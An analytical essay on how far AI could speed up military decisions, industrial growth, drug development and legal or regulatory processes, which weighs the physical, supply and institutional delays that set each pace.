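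Targeting involves many such decisions at once. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied a US Army corps in which about 20 people using AI software could do targeting work that had occupied more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision. This is a large gain in throughput, but it doesn't show how long a single target takes from detection to strike. In *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), Probasco and colleagues warn that such systems can fail in situations they weren't designed for and that officers may trust them too readily.

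Air defence probably gains the most from a quick decision, because the attacker sets the deadline. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 24 kilometres away that is flying at 300 metres per second, which gives the ship 80 seconds. Tracking the missile takes 10 seconds, and each interceptor takes 20 seconds to hit or miss. A crew that needs 40 seconds to decide on each launch has time for one shot, while a system that decides in one second has time for three. If each shot has a 70% chance of success, the ship's chance of stopping the missile rises from 70% to 97%. Deciding in a tenth of a second would add nothing, since there would still be no time for a fourth shot.

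The extra shots use up interceptors, however, and a warship generally has to return to port to reload its launchers. Ground forces have the same problem. Suppose an army has 2,000 missiles in store and receives another 100 a day. Its staff finds 100 targets a day and fires one missile at each. AI then raises the number of targets to 1,000 a day. The store runs out on the third day, and the army goes back to firing 100 missiles a day, however many targets it finds. Over a month it fires 5,000 missiles. Without AI it would have fired 3,000 and still had 2,000 in store. Fast targeting could decide a two-day war, but in a longer one its main benefit would be a better choice of targets for the missiles that arrive.

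How quickly new missiles arrive depends on factories and transport, and transport in Europe is slow partly because of paperwork. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that one EU country still required 45 days' notice before foreign military equipment could cross its border. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a limit of three days in peacetime. That would cut the country's notice period by 42 days, far more than any staff could save by planning faster. Repairs can also be slow, and the US Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that more than 10,000 parts for the F-35 fighter were waiting for repair. Software might schedule the repairs better, but it would not supply the missing technicians, tools and spare parts.

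### When a lead accumulates

A small lead in each cycle can grow into a large one, depending on what the winner carries into the next cycle. Two rivals might have cycles of four and five days, like the armies with the fast and slow staffs. If each cycle increases a side's strength by 10%, the faster side pulls further and further ahead. If each cycle adds a fixed amount, the faster side's total gains stay 25% larger. If both sides must send their supplies on the same weekly train, and both can be ready in time, the lead disappears.

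| What each cycle brings | Faster side's gains relative to the slower side's after 100 days | After 200 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth in strength | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| A fixed gain | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| A place on the weekly train | equal | equal |

(The first row compares the two sides' total strength, starting from the same level.)

Winning one trading race gives a firm no head start in the next, although the profits can pay for faster equipment. A batch auction collects orders and executes them together at set times, so an order that arrives early has no advantage over one that arrives just before the deadline. In business, a company's early lead may compound if customers attract more customers. In war, a single victory can decide the outcome if it captures the other side's only port.

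Winning can also lengthen the winner's cycle. An advancing army moves away from its depots while its opponent falls back towards its own. If each advance adds half a day to the supply journey, the army that plans in a minute is back to a five-day cycle after two advances.

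## The pace of factories and supply chains

The army that used AI to find 1,000 targets a day soon went back to firing 100 missiles a day, because its suppliers delivered only that many. How quickly suppliers can deliver more depends on three durations. Production time is how long it takes to make one missile, chip or transformer. Lead time is how long it takes from ordering a product or facility to having it in use. Doubling time is how long a growing stock, such as the world's robots, takes to double.

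The times needed to make a product, build a factory for it, and double the number of those factories can differ widely. An advanced chip takes a few months to make, but the plant that makes it can take more than three years to build. The number of such plants could still double in less than three years if companies built enough of them at once.

### One chip and the plant behind it

An advanced chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. The plant coats the wafer with a thin film, projects a pattern onto it with light, etches away the unwanted material, and repeats this for each layer. This takes about 90 days, according to the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series on how fast an automated economy could grow. The manufacturer then tests the chips, cuts them apart, packages them and tests them again, which takes several more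 weeks.

Those 90 days matter little to someone who buys a standard chip from a busy plant. If the plant starts 1,000 wafers a day, it also finishes 1,000 a day and has 90,000 in progress. The wait matters much more to the chip's designers. If an error shows up only in the finished chip, they have to correct the design and send new wafers through. Three such corrections in a row take at least nine months, even if an AI system finds each error in a minute.

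A new chip plant can take years to start volume production. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Engineers at a new plant have to install and adjust the machines, then raise the yield, which is the share of chips that work. Binder counts the rise in yield among the delays that full automation could not remove, along with the hardening of concrete and the curing of furnace linings. But yield seems different from the other two, because engineers raise it by studying one batch and adjusting the next. An AI system that learned more from each batch might need fewer batches.

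Simpler factories take less time to build. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the shortest realistic time for a robot factory in China at six to nine months, though ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

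### Waiting in the queue

A factory needs about three months to build a large power transformer, but buyers wait years for one. Binder attributes the difference to the queue of earlier orders, and says the same of the long waits for turbines and aircraft.

Suppose a factory finishes 100 transformers a year and already has 300 orders. A new customer waits three years for the factory to reach the order and then three months for workers to build the transformer. If the workers build each transformer in half the time but the factory still completes only 100 a year, the customer gets it six weeks sooner. Doubling the factory's output would save a year and a half, but that would probably require a second factory. The customer could also pay to jump the queue, which would make everyone else wait longer.

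Memory chips ran short in 2026, when AI data centres bought much of the supply. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* called RAM "a good indicator of what a speed crunch looks like". The buyers had plenty of money, but new memory plants take years to build, so in the meantime the extra spending mostly determined who got the existing chips.

### The cost of hurrying

Money can shorten a lead time, but each month saved tends to cost more than the one before. In 1989 the management scholars Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool called this effect "time compression diseconomies". In their example, business students may learn less in a one-year course than in a two-year one, even if the school doubles every other input.

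Suppose 100 workers can build a plant in 12 months. Finishing in six might take 300 workers instead of 200, because crews get in each other's way and some have to wait for concrete to harden. The job then takes 1,800 worker-months instead of 1,200, so the labour bill rises by half. The bill would more than double only if the faster job needed more than 400 workers, which can happen when a project is already close to its shortest possible schedule.

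Wars show what happens when governments need something urgently and spend accordingly. Denain and Rivière collected figures on how fast production grew before and after such shocks:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold |
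| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold |

The rubber industry grew fastest, but it started from almost nothing and took four years even with massive public funding. The table shows that output climbs over several years after the money arrives, even when a government can order car factories to make tanks. It leaves out costs, so it can't show what each saved month was worth.

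### Robot production with people in charge

Robots matter more than most products here, because enough of them could build the next factories. Denain and Rivière estimate how many companies made in 2025 and how fast yearly production had been growing since 2022:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
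| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The average doubling time is about three years. The figure for humanoid robots is a poor guide to the future because most buyers want them for research or marketing and because production started from a few hundred.

Denain and Rivière use wartime experience to estimate how fast robot production would grow if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work. Comparable wartime shocks multiplied yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar increase would double production of the established types of robot every 10 to 16 months. But if demand surged at the end of 2027, humanoid makers would spend much of 2028 building factories.

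Humanoid robots would also need gears. An electric motor spins fast with little force, and a part called a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid uses six of them, so current output would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any. That is about 30 times the number built in 2025. If humanoid production kept growing at its recent pace and gear makers did not expand, it would reach this limit in two and a half years.

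Reducer production would probably expand, because reducers don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More dexterous hands would lower these numbers because they need many actuators. Tesla's current design has about 50 in each hand.

This estimate's main weakness is that it stops just as automation becomes important. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run everything, and mostly leave out robots that build robots. They acknowledge that such robots would shorten the timeline after the first few waves of production. Their figures are therefore much more informative about the first three years than about the next ten.

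### AI-directed workers

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) assume that AI can do all the thinking, and they expect industry to go through three stages. First, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching them through phone cameras and advising each one in real time. Robots then take over the physical work, including making more robots. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which machines on the scale of atoms build a wide range of structures.

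Davidson and Hadshar think AI direction alone might raise physical output about tenfold. They expect a factor of 2 from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, a factor of 3 from running every company as well as the top ones, and another factor of 2 from moving office workers into manual jobs. The product is 12, which they round down.

Each factor is open to doubt. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, so there aren't enough office workers to double the manual workforce. The factor of 3 also looks high. Binder concludes from research on why some factories do better than others that AI could close only about a third of the gap between average and top plants. A top plant produces roughly 50% more than an average one from the same inputs, so closing a third of that gap would raise output by less than a fifth.

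The biggest obstacle to a quick tenfold gain is probably the machines. Ten times as much work needs far more steel, power and equipment, and even a well-advised worker has to wait for the lathe. Binder's growth rates imply that US plants could get only about twice as much from their existing equipment by running it every hour of the week. The tenfold gain might be possible eventually, but only after people had spent time building more equipment.

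For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every third doubling, nine doublings take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25 years, instead of nine years at a constant growth rate.

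They still expect physical growth to start later than software growth and to be slower. Mental tasks are easier to automate because they leave more data behind and avoid the complications of the physical world. Software also improves faster. AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. A company that has trained a capable model can run millions of copies at once, but even with a perfect robot design it would need years to build millions of robots.

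### What the input-output tables allow

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made and machines did all the work. He combines the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, with related tables that list the buildings and machines each industry owns.

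The calculation needs four quantities. Let x be a list of how much each of 398 industries produces, A the goods they use up per dollar of output, D the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and B the equipment they need to have. Then

(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here I is the identity matrix, which stands for the output itself. The left side is the output that remains after replacing the goods used up and the equipment worn out, and the right side is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. Binder looks for the mix of industries that gives the highest g. Suppose an economy has only one industry, and each dollar of output uses up 40 cents of goods, wears out 10 cents of equipment and requires 80 cents' worth of equipment. That leaves 50 cents to invest, so the economy can grow by 0.5/0.8, or about 63%, a year.

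The full calculation gives these doubling times as Binder adds one complication after another:

| Complication added | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night, with maintenance stops |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers have to be built | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
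| Equipment takes one month and buildings six months to become useful | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Part of the output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder describes the result as a doubling about every year. That holds only if the owners reinvest nearly everything, which he expects competition between countries and companies to encourage.

Some of the inputs also favor fast growth more than they appear to. In a later summary, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. But in his own table from the series, the doubling time for plants that run day and night is 0.9 years with the central costs and 1.5 years with the tenfold ones. Doubling the mining equipment is meant to cover the switch away from fossil fuels too. Yet his separate calculation for solar power with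 batteries gives a doubling time of about 1.5 years, before any construction delays. That calculation allows for only four hours of storage, which he agrees is not enough.

### Delays matter more when growth is fast

The third part of the series explains how lead times limit growth. Let a be the growth rate if new equipment worked immediately, and L the delay before it does. The actual rate g then satisfies

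g = a·e^(−gL)

A faster-growing economy loses more by waiting, because capital tied up in an unfinished factory could have multiplied in the meantime. Solving the equation for two values of a gives these doubling times:

| Delay before equipment is useful | a = 1 per year | a = 2 per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 months | 4.2 months |
| 6 months | 11.8 months | 7.3 months |
| 2 years | 19.5 months | 13.8 months |

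With no delay, equipment that is twice as productive halves the doubling time. With a two-year delay, it shortens the doubling time by less than a third. (The economy can still double in less time than a factory takes to build, because more factories are always under construction.)

Binder thinks better use of known methods could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. A fully automated plant needs no offices or canteens. With cheap robot labour, some old production methods would become attractive again. He gives the example of a 1947 steel mill, which used more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel.

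### Getting from here to there

Today's economy produces the wrong mix of goods for rapid growth. Machinery is about 1% of US output, compared with 17% in Binder's fastest-growing mix. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition, with a planner deciding at every moment what each industry should produce and build while keeping consumption at or above today's level. Of the industries that matter most, electricity and other utilities take the longest to grow, and their output cannot double within the first two years. With realistic construction delays, the first doubling takes about four years and the next takes roughly two more.

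The planner in this model decides instantly and makes no mistakes. The four years come entirely from existing industrial capacity and the time new equipment takes to become useful, so a faster mind could shorten them only by finding better production methods.

More investment helps only up to a point. With a half-year construction delay, raising the share of output that people invest from 30% to 50% cuts the time to the first doubling from 5.3 to 4.3 years. Going from 50% to about 70% saves only about two more months, and going higher saves nothing, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster, however much there is to invest. This is much the same effect that Dierickx and Cool described, on the scale of a whole economy.

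The most serious objection to Binder's estimate concerns chips. The tables treat semiconductors as one industry, in which a dollar buys an average amount of equipment. But the most advanced chips require lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. A commenter on the series doubted that the world could double its production of such chips every year with current technology, whatever it spent. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. He also conceded that he hadn't investigated the question in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector. His reply is convincing for the long run, when the industry has already grown, but much less so for the first few years, when everyone would be ordering from the same few suppliers.

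### Physical speed limits

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is about how fast growth could become with much better technology. Energy sets one limit. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it. An economy that runs on such panels can grow by at most a tenth per day, which means doubling in about seven days.

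Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designs a panel for one year of use, a thin plastic film that robots roll out over the ground like the sheeting farmers lay over their fields. The whole system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, generates the energy used to make it in about ten days. Once he includes the factories that make it and the time to build them, the shortest doubling time is 16 days. Other versions of the design give between about ten days and a month.

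Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar range by comparing machines with animals, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days. Neither figure is a forecast. Binder's design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours rather than a year. His estimate also covers only the energy supply. He thinks robots and silicon chips, which have much longer supply chains, could well slow growth more.

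### Why the estimates differ

The three studies measure the growth of different things, which explains part of the disagreement:

| Study | What doubles | Doubling time | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | yearly robot production | about 3 years now; 10–16 months for established types after a surge in demand | people |
| Davidson and Hadshar | number of robots | about a year at first | AI and robots |
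| Binder | physical output of the economy | about 4 years for the first doubling of utilities, then 1 to 2 years | AI and robots |

The most important assumption is full automation. Binder argues that a few remaining human tasks would do little to slow growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from all the other jobs could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. He expects AI to have taken over the last tasks by then. But a 20-fold increase is only a little more than four doublings, and reaching it would require displaced workers to learn the remaining work and move to where it is.

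History gives some support to both sides. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculate that private businesses would have missed 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. Improving machines at their existing tasks contributed little compared with giving them new ones. Rapid growth therefore depends on automation continuing to spread into work that people still do, and the input-output tables can't be used to predict whether it will. Vasco Grilo made a similar objection when he shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. He thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion was possible but provided very little evidence about how likely it was.

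The studies differ much less on the first two years than on the first ten. Denain and Rivière expect factory construction to take up much of the first year, and utilities in Binder's model take more than two years to double. Only Davidson and Hadshar's AI-directed workers might raise output much sooner, and nobody has tested that idea across even one industry.

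## The pace of biology, medicine and law

A new chip plant can take more than three years to start volume production, mostly because it has to be built first. A new drug usually takes much longer, even if an existing factory can make it. Drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020 took about 10.5 years to go from the start of human trials to approval, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

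Part of that time depends on how fast cells and diseases change, and part on rules set by officials. The two are often hard to separate. If a regulator asks for a year of data on each patient, scientists can't collect it in less than a year, but the regulator could ask for six months instead.

### From the first cells to approval

Early laboratory work depends on living material. Amodei, who used to be a biologist, notes that cell cultures can take days or weeks and animal experiments months. International guidelines call for safety studies of up to six months in rodents and nine months in other animals. Tests of whether a drug causes cancer in rats usually last two years, which is most of a rat's life. Companies can run many of these studies alongside the first human trials.

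Human trials have three phases. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* describes the usual sizes: up to 100 people, mostly healthy, in phase I, 100 to 500 patients in phase II, and often thousands in phase III. These are the average times behind the figure of 10.5 years:

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Phase I: is the drug safe enough to continue? | 2.3 |
| Phase II: does it seem to work? | 3.6 |
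| Phase III: do the benefits outweigh the harms? | 3.3 |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 |

A regulator who decided instantly would save 1.3 years, making the whole process only 1.14 times as fast. Review takes an even smaller share of the time for cancer drugs. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found median times of 75 months for clinical development and 6 months for approval.

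Regulators affect development time more through the evidence they ask for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant accelerated approval based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Drugs approved this way finish clinical development about three years sooner. Accelerated approval probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the FDA reserves it for promising drugs against serious diseases.

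Trial length also varies by disease. The average trial lasts 1.1 years for drugs that treat the eyes and ears and 3.9 years for those that treat cancer or act on the immune system, according to *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies*.

### What AI has shortened so far

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein it blocks and to design the molecule. The company identified the protein at the end of 2019. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from there to a candidate drug took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review of AI in drug research, puts the usual time at three to five years.

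The human trials have gone at a more ordinary speed. *AI Meets IPF*, an Insilico article on Springer Nature Communities, describes a phase II trial that ran from June 2023 to August 2024. Each of the 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group that took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 in the placebo group. But the 60-milligram group had only 18 patients, so the true gain could plausibly have been anywhere from 11 to 186 millilitres, and Insilico needed a larger and longer trial.

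Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient in phase III had received a dose. The trial's lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if all went well. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the company's planned dates, which show where that time goes:

| Step | Planned end | Months |
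|---|---|---|
| Recruit 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 |
| Treat the last patient for 52 weeks | November 2029 | 12 |
| Obtain the first results | December 2029 | 1 |
| Prepare the application | March 2030 | 3 |
| Wait for the review | September 2030 | 6 |

Analysis and paperwork take 4 of the 48 months. If AI did both instantly, approval would come in August 2030, or May at the earliest, depending on how much of the work the company could do in advance. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that after discovery "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

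Under this plan, the drug will take ten years and nine months to go from target to approval. Discovery at the usual speed would have taken 1.5 to 3.5 years longer, so AI shortens the total by 12% to 25%.

Recruitment takes more than half of the remaining time, and biology doesn't really limit its speed. More than 3 million people worldwide have the disease, and the trial needs only about 12 new patients a month. With the expected 50 hospitals, that is one patient per hospital every four months. The phase II hospitals recruited nearly 50% faster than that. If the new hospitals could match them, recruitment would take 18 months instead of 26. Doubling the number of hospitals might also halve the wait, though each added hospital has to train staff, sign contracts and get ethical approval before it can enrol anyone.

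### A vaccine in 342 days

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how much shorter the usual wait can be when governments hurry. Chinese researchers had published the virus's genome by 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health chose the vaccine's design two days later, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 18 December that year.

| Period in 2020 | Days | Main work |
|---|---|---|
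| 11–13 January | 2 | design the vaccine |
| 13 January – 16 March | 63 | make and check the first batch, get permission to test it |
| 16 March – 27 July | 133 | run the early trials |
| 27 July – 30 November | 126 | run the main trial |
| 30 November – 18 December | 18 | review the results |

The design took so little time because researchers had spent years working on related viruses and messenger RNA vaccines. An instant design would have saved two days out of 342.

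Moderna saved far more time by overlapping steps. It started phase II in May, before phase I had finished, and phase III less than two weeks after publishing the first phase I results. In August the US government agreed to pay about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses, months before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. If it had failed, the doses would have been worthless. The risk was financial rather than medical, and few companies would take it without government money.

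Other waits were physical, such as the four weeks between the two injections. The researchers counted infections only from two weeks after the second injection, and then had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus in daily life. The plan called for 151 cases of COVID-19, and a severe autumn wave brought 196 by the final analysis, 185 of them in the placebo group. A larger trial or a worse epidemic would have produced the cases sooner. But the FDA also wanted at least half of the volunteers to be followed for two months after their last injection, so no number of early infections would have been enough.

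Amodei argues that COVID vaccines like Moderna's should have been approved in about two months rather than nine. Moderna's vaccine took nine months to go from the first injection of a volunteer to authorisation. Two months after that injection, in mid-May 2020, the company had neutralising antibody results from just eight people. To approve the vaccine then, the FDA would have had to accept antibodies as proof of protection. Researchers could also have deliberately infected volunteers, as a British team did in 2021, but in early 2020 doctors had no reliable treatment to offer anyone who became seriously ill.

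### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei nevertheless forecasts that within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving, biology and medicine could make the progress that people alone would have made in 50 to 100 years. By powerful AI he means millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He imagines it running whole research projects, directing robots and human assistants, and inventing new methods, not just analysing data others have collected.

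His main reason is that a few discoveries drive most of the progress. He estimates that about one major tool or technique a year, such as CRISPR gene editing, accounts for more than half of it. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Because most discoveries don't depend on one another, many teams of AI systems could work on them in parallel.

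Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments must still be done in sequence. He is more open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years.

The historical evidence is less clear than he suggests. Successful researchers also get more money and better laboratories, which helps them succeed again. Part of the delay with CRISPR came from missing data. Researchers recognised fragments of viral DNA in the bacterial sequences only in the early 2000s, once databases contained enough viral genomes to compare them with.

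Clinical trials are a bigger difficulty. *Timelines of translational science* reports a median of 29 years between the start of a new technology and its first clinical trial, and 8 years between the start of trials and the first approval. If AI made the first part ten times faster and left the second unchanged, the total would fall from 37 years to about 11, a speed-up of 3.4. For a tenfold speed-up overall, trials and approval would also have to take no more than about ten months.

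Amodei thinks they could take about a year. He attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work, because researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. A common rule of thumb says that each of the two groups in a trial needs

n = 16/d²

patients, where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation between patients. If the benefit doubles, the trial needs a quarter as many people. The next table assumes that 12 patients join each month, as in Insilico's plan, and that each is treated for a year. The last column uses another rule of thumb: if none of n treated patients has a certain side effect, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3/n.

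| Benefit (d) | Patients needed | Months until the last patient finishes | Side effects that could go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 800 | 79 | up to 0.75% |
| 0.4 | 200 | 29 | up to 3% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 16 | up to 12% |

A much better drug makes the trial much shorter, which supports Amodei's argument. However, a trial with 50 patients could miss a serious harm that affects one patient in ten. Doctors might accept that risk for a fatal lung disease but not for a drug that healthy people take for decades. Each patient also still needs the full year of treatment. Amodei acknowledges this problem for ageing, which takes decades, and hopes for better measurements or for laboratory models that predict what will happen in people.

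A century's worth of drugs could still reach patients within about ten years if companies tested them all at once and most worked the first time. But if researchers had to learn from one drug's results before designing the next, they could complete only one round of trials in a decade at today's pace.

Other critics think Amodei expects too little. AI systems might become far more capable than the best scientists, and robots could run many more experiments. A reader commenting on Asimov Press points out that the mathematician John von Neumann never discovered a drug, but helped invent the computers that others later used to discover many. AI might similarly speed up medicine by changing how people do research. This is plausible, though computers took decades to become important in drug research. Rentosertib supports Amodei's view of discovery better than his view of trials, but today's AI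 is not the kind he has in mind.

### Courts, laws and permits

Waits in courts and ministries come almost entirely from rules, but they can be as long as a clinical trial. In recent US federal court statistics, the median time from filing to trial in a civil case is roughly three years, and the median appeal takes about ten months. European Union laws agreed at first reading between 2014 and 2019 took around 18 months on average, and more contentious ones take longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's general data protection law in January 2012, but the law did not apply until May 2018.

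Permits can take even longer. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality calculated in 2020 that full environmental reviews of large American projects had taken 4.5 years on average. In 2023 Congress set a limit of two years for most of them. In April 2025 the Interior Department announced an emergency procedure for energy and mining projects that would take at most 28 days. This reduction came from officials' decision to spend less time on analysis and on hearing from the public, not from any change in the land and rivers under review.

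### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a dispute over military AI, one side could decide in days but a court needed months. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and a week after the meeting Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a supply chain risk to the military.

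Anthropic sued in Washington and San Francisco, because Hegseth had used two different laws:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after Anthropic sued |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in both courts | 0 |
| 26 March | San Francisco judge temporarily blocks one designation | 17 |
| 8 April | Washington court refuses to pause the other | 30 |
| 19 May | date set for the Washington hearing | 71 |
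| late August | San Francisco judge strikes down the first designation | about 170 |
| 25 September | Washington court upholds the second, by 2 votes to 1 | 200 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case | 218 |

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington court had promised to move quickly because Anthropic was likely to suffer irreparable harm. The court decided faster than the typical appeals court, but still after the designation took effect. On 6 March the Pentagon had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. That period ended on 2 September, more than three weeks before the ruling.

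A faster lawyer could have done little about this, because Anthropic sued within a week of the designation, and 129 of the 200 days fell between the date set for the hearing and the decision. The early orders mattered more, because they determined which side the wait would hurt. In San Francisco, the government had to hold off while the judge considered the case, but in Washington the designation stayed in effect. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The full Washington court had still not decided whether to rehear the case when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) discussed its options on 20 November.

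### A rule that loosens in stages

Regulators can choose something between a long wait and no wait. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Doctors approve each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients, review each one afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of creams and similar treatments, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

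Because the stages depend on the number of patients, a popular service would move through them quickly. With ten new patients a day, the first stage would last ten days. But acne creams often need six to twelve weeks to work. By the end of the stage, the doctors could see whether the prescriptions were sensible, but not whether the patients' skin had improved. Adding a minimum number of weeks to each stage would fix this, but would also make the wait longer.

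### Two days to save a bank's depositors

Institutions can also move very fast when waiting is clearly worse. On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in California, and by the next morning they had requested another $100 billion. Regulators closed the bank on Friday. About 55 hours later, on Sunday evening, the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) announced that all depositors would get their money back, including deposits above the usual insurance limit of $250,000. Customers could use their accounts on Monday.

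The officials could act this quickly because a 1991 law already gave them the power. They needed two-thirds majorities on two boards and the agreement of the Treasury secretary, who had to consult the president. If Congress had needed to pass a new law first, the rescue would probably have taken much longer.

The same institutions were slow before and after that weekend. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had known about serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but had not forced it to fix them in time. Afterwards, the FDIC had to recover from other banks the roughly $16 billion cost of protecting uninsured depositors there and at another failed bank. It proposed a rule in May, invited comments, and adopted the final version in November, eight months after the weekend in which regulators decided to protect the depositors.

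### What the delay is for

Those eight months gave the banks a chance to object before they had to pay. A fair hearing needs time for each side to see the other's evidence and answer it. In its brief to the Washington court, Anthropic (2026) says it received Hegseth's formal determination only on 19 March, ten days after it sued. If a court had ruled in the first week, it would have heard from Anthropic before the company had seen that document.

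Delay can also reveal mistakes. In September 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly asked for better evidence of its safety. While she waited, doctors in other countries discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. More than 10,000 children were affected worldwide but very few in the United States, where the drug never went on sale. Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first objected. The extra time was useful because evidence was accumulating from people taking the drug elsewhere.

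Some delays give people time to decide whether they agree. Volunteers in a trial need to understand the risks before they accept them, and residents need to find out about a planned mine before they can oppose it. AI can explain a long document in a minute, but people still need time to think about it and discuss it.

A file that sits unread on a desk for three months serves none of these purposes, and shortening that wait requires only staff or software. One can tell useful delay from waste by asking whether anyone learns something during the wait, or gets a say they would not otherwise have had. Insilico's year of treatment is clearly useful by this test. Much of its 26 months of recruitment probably isn't, since a trial with more hospitals would produce the same findings sooner.

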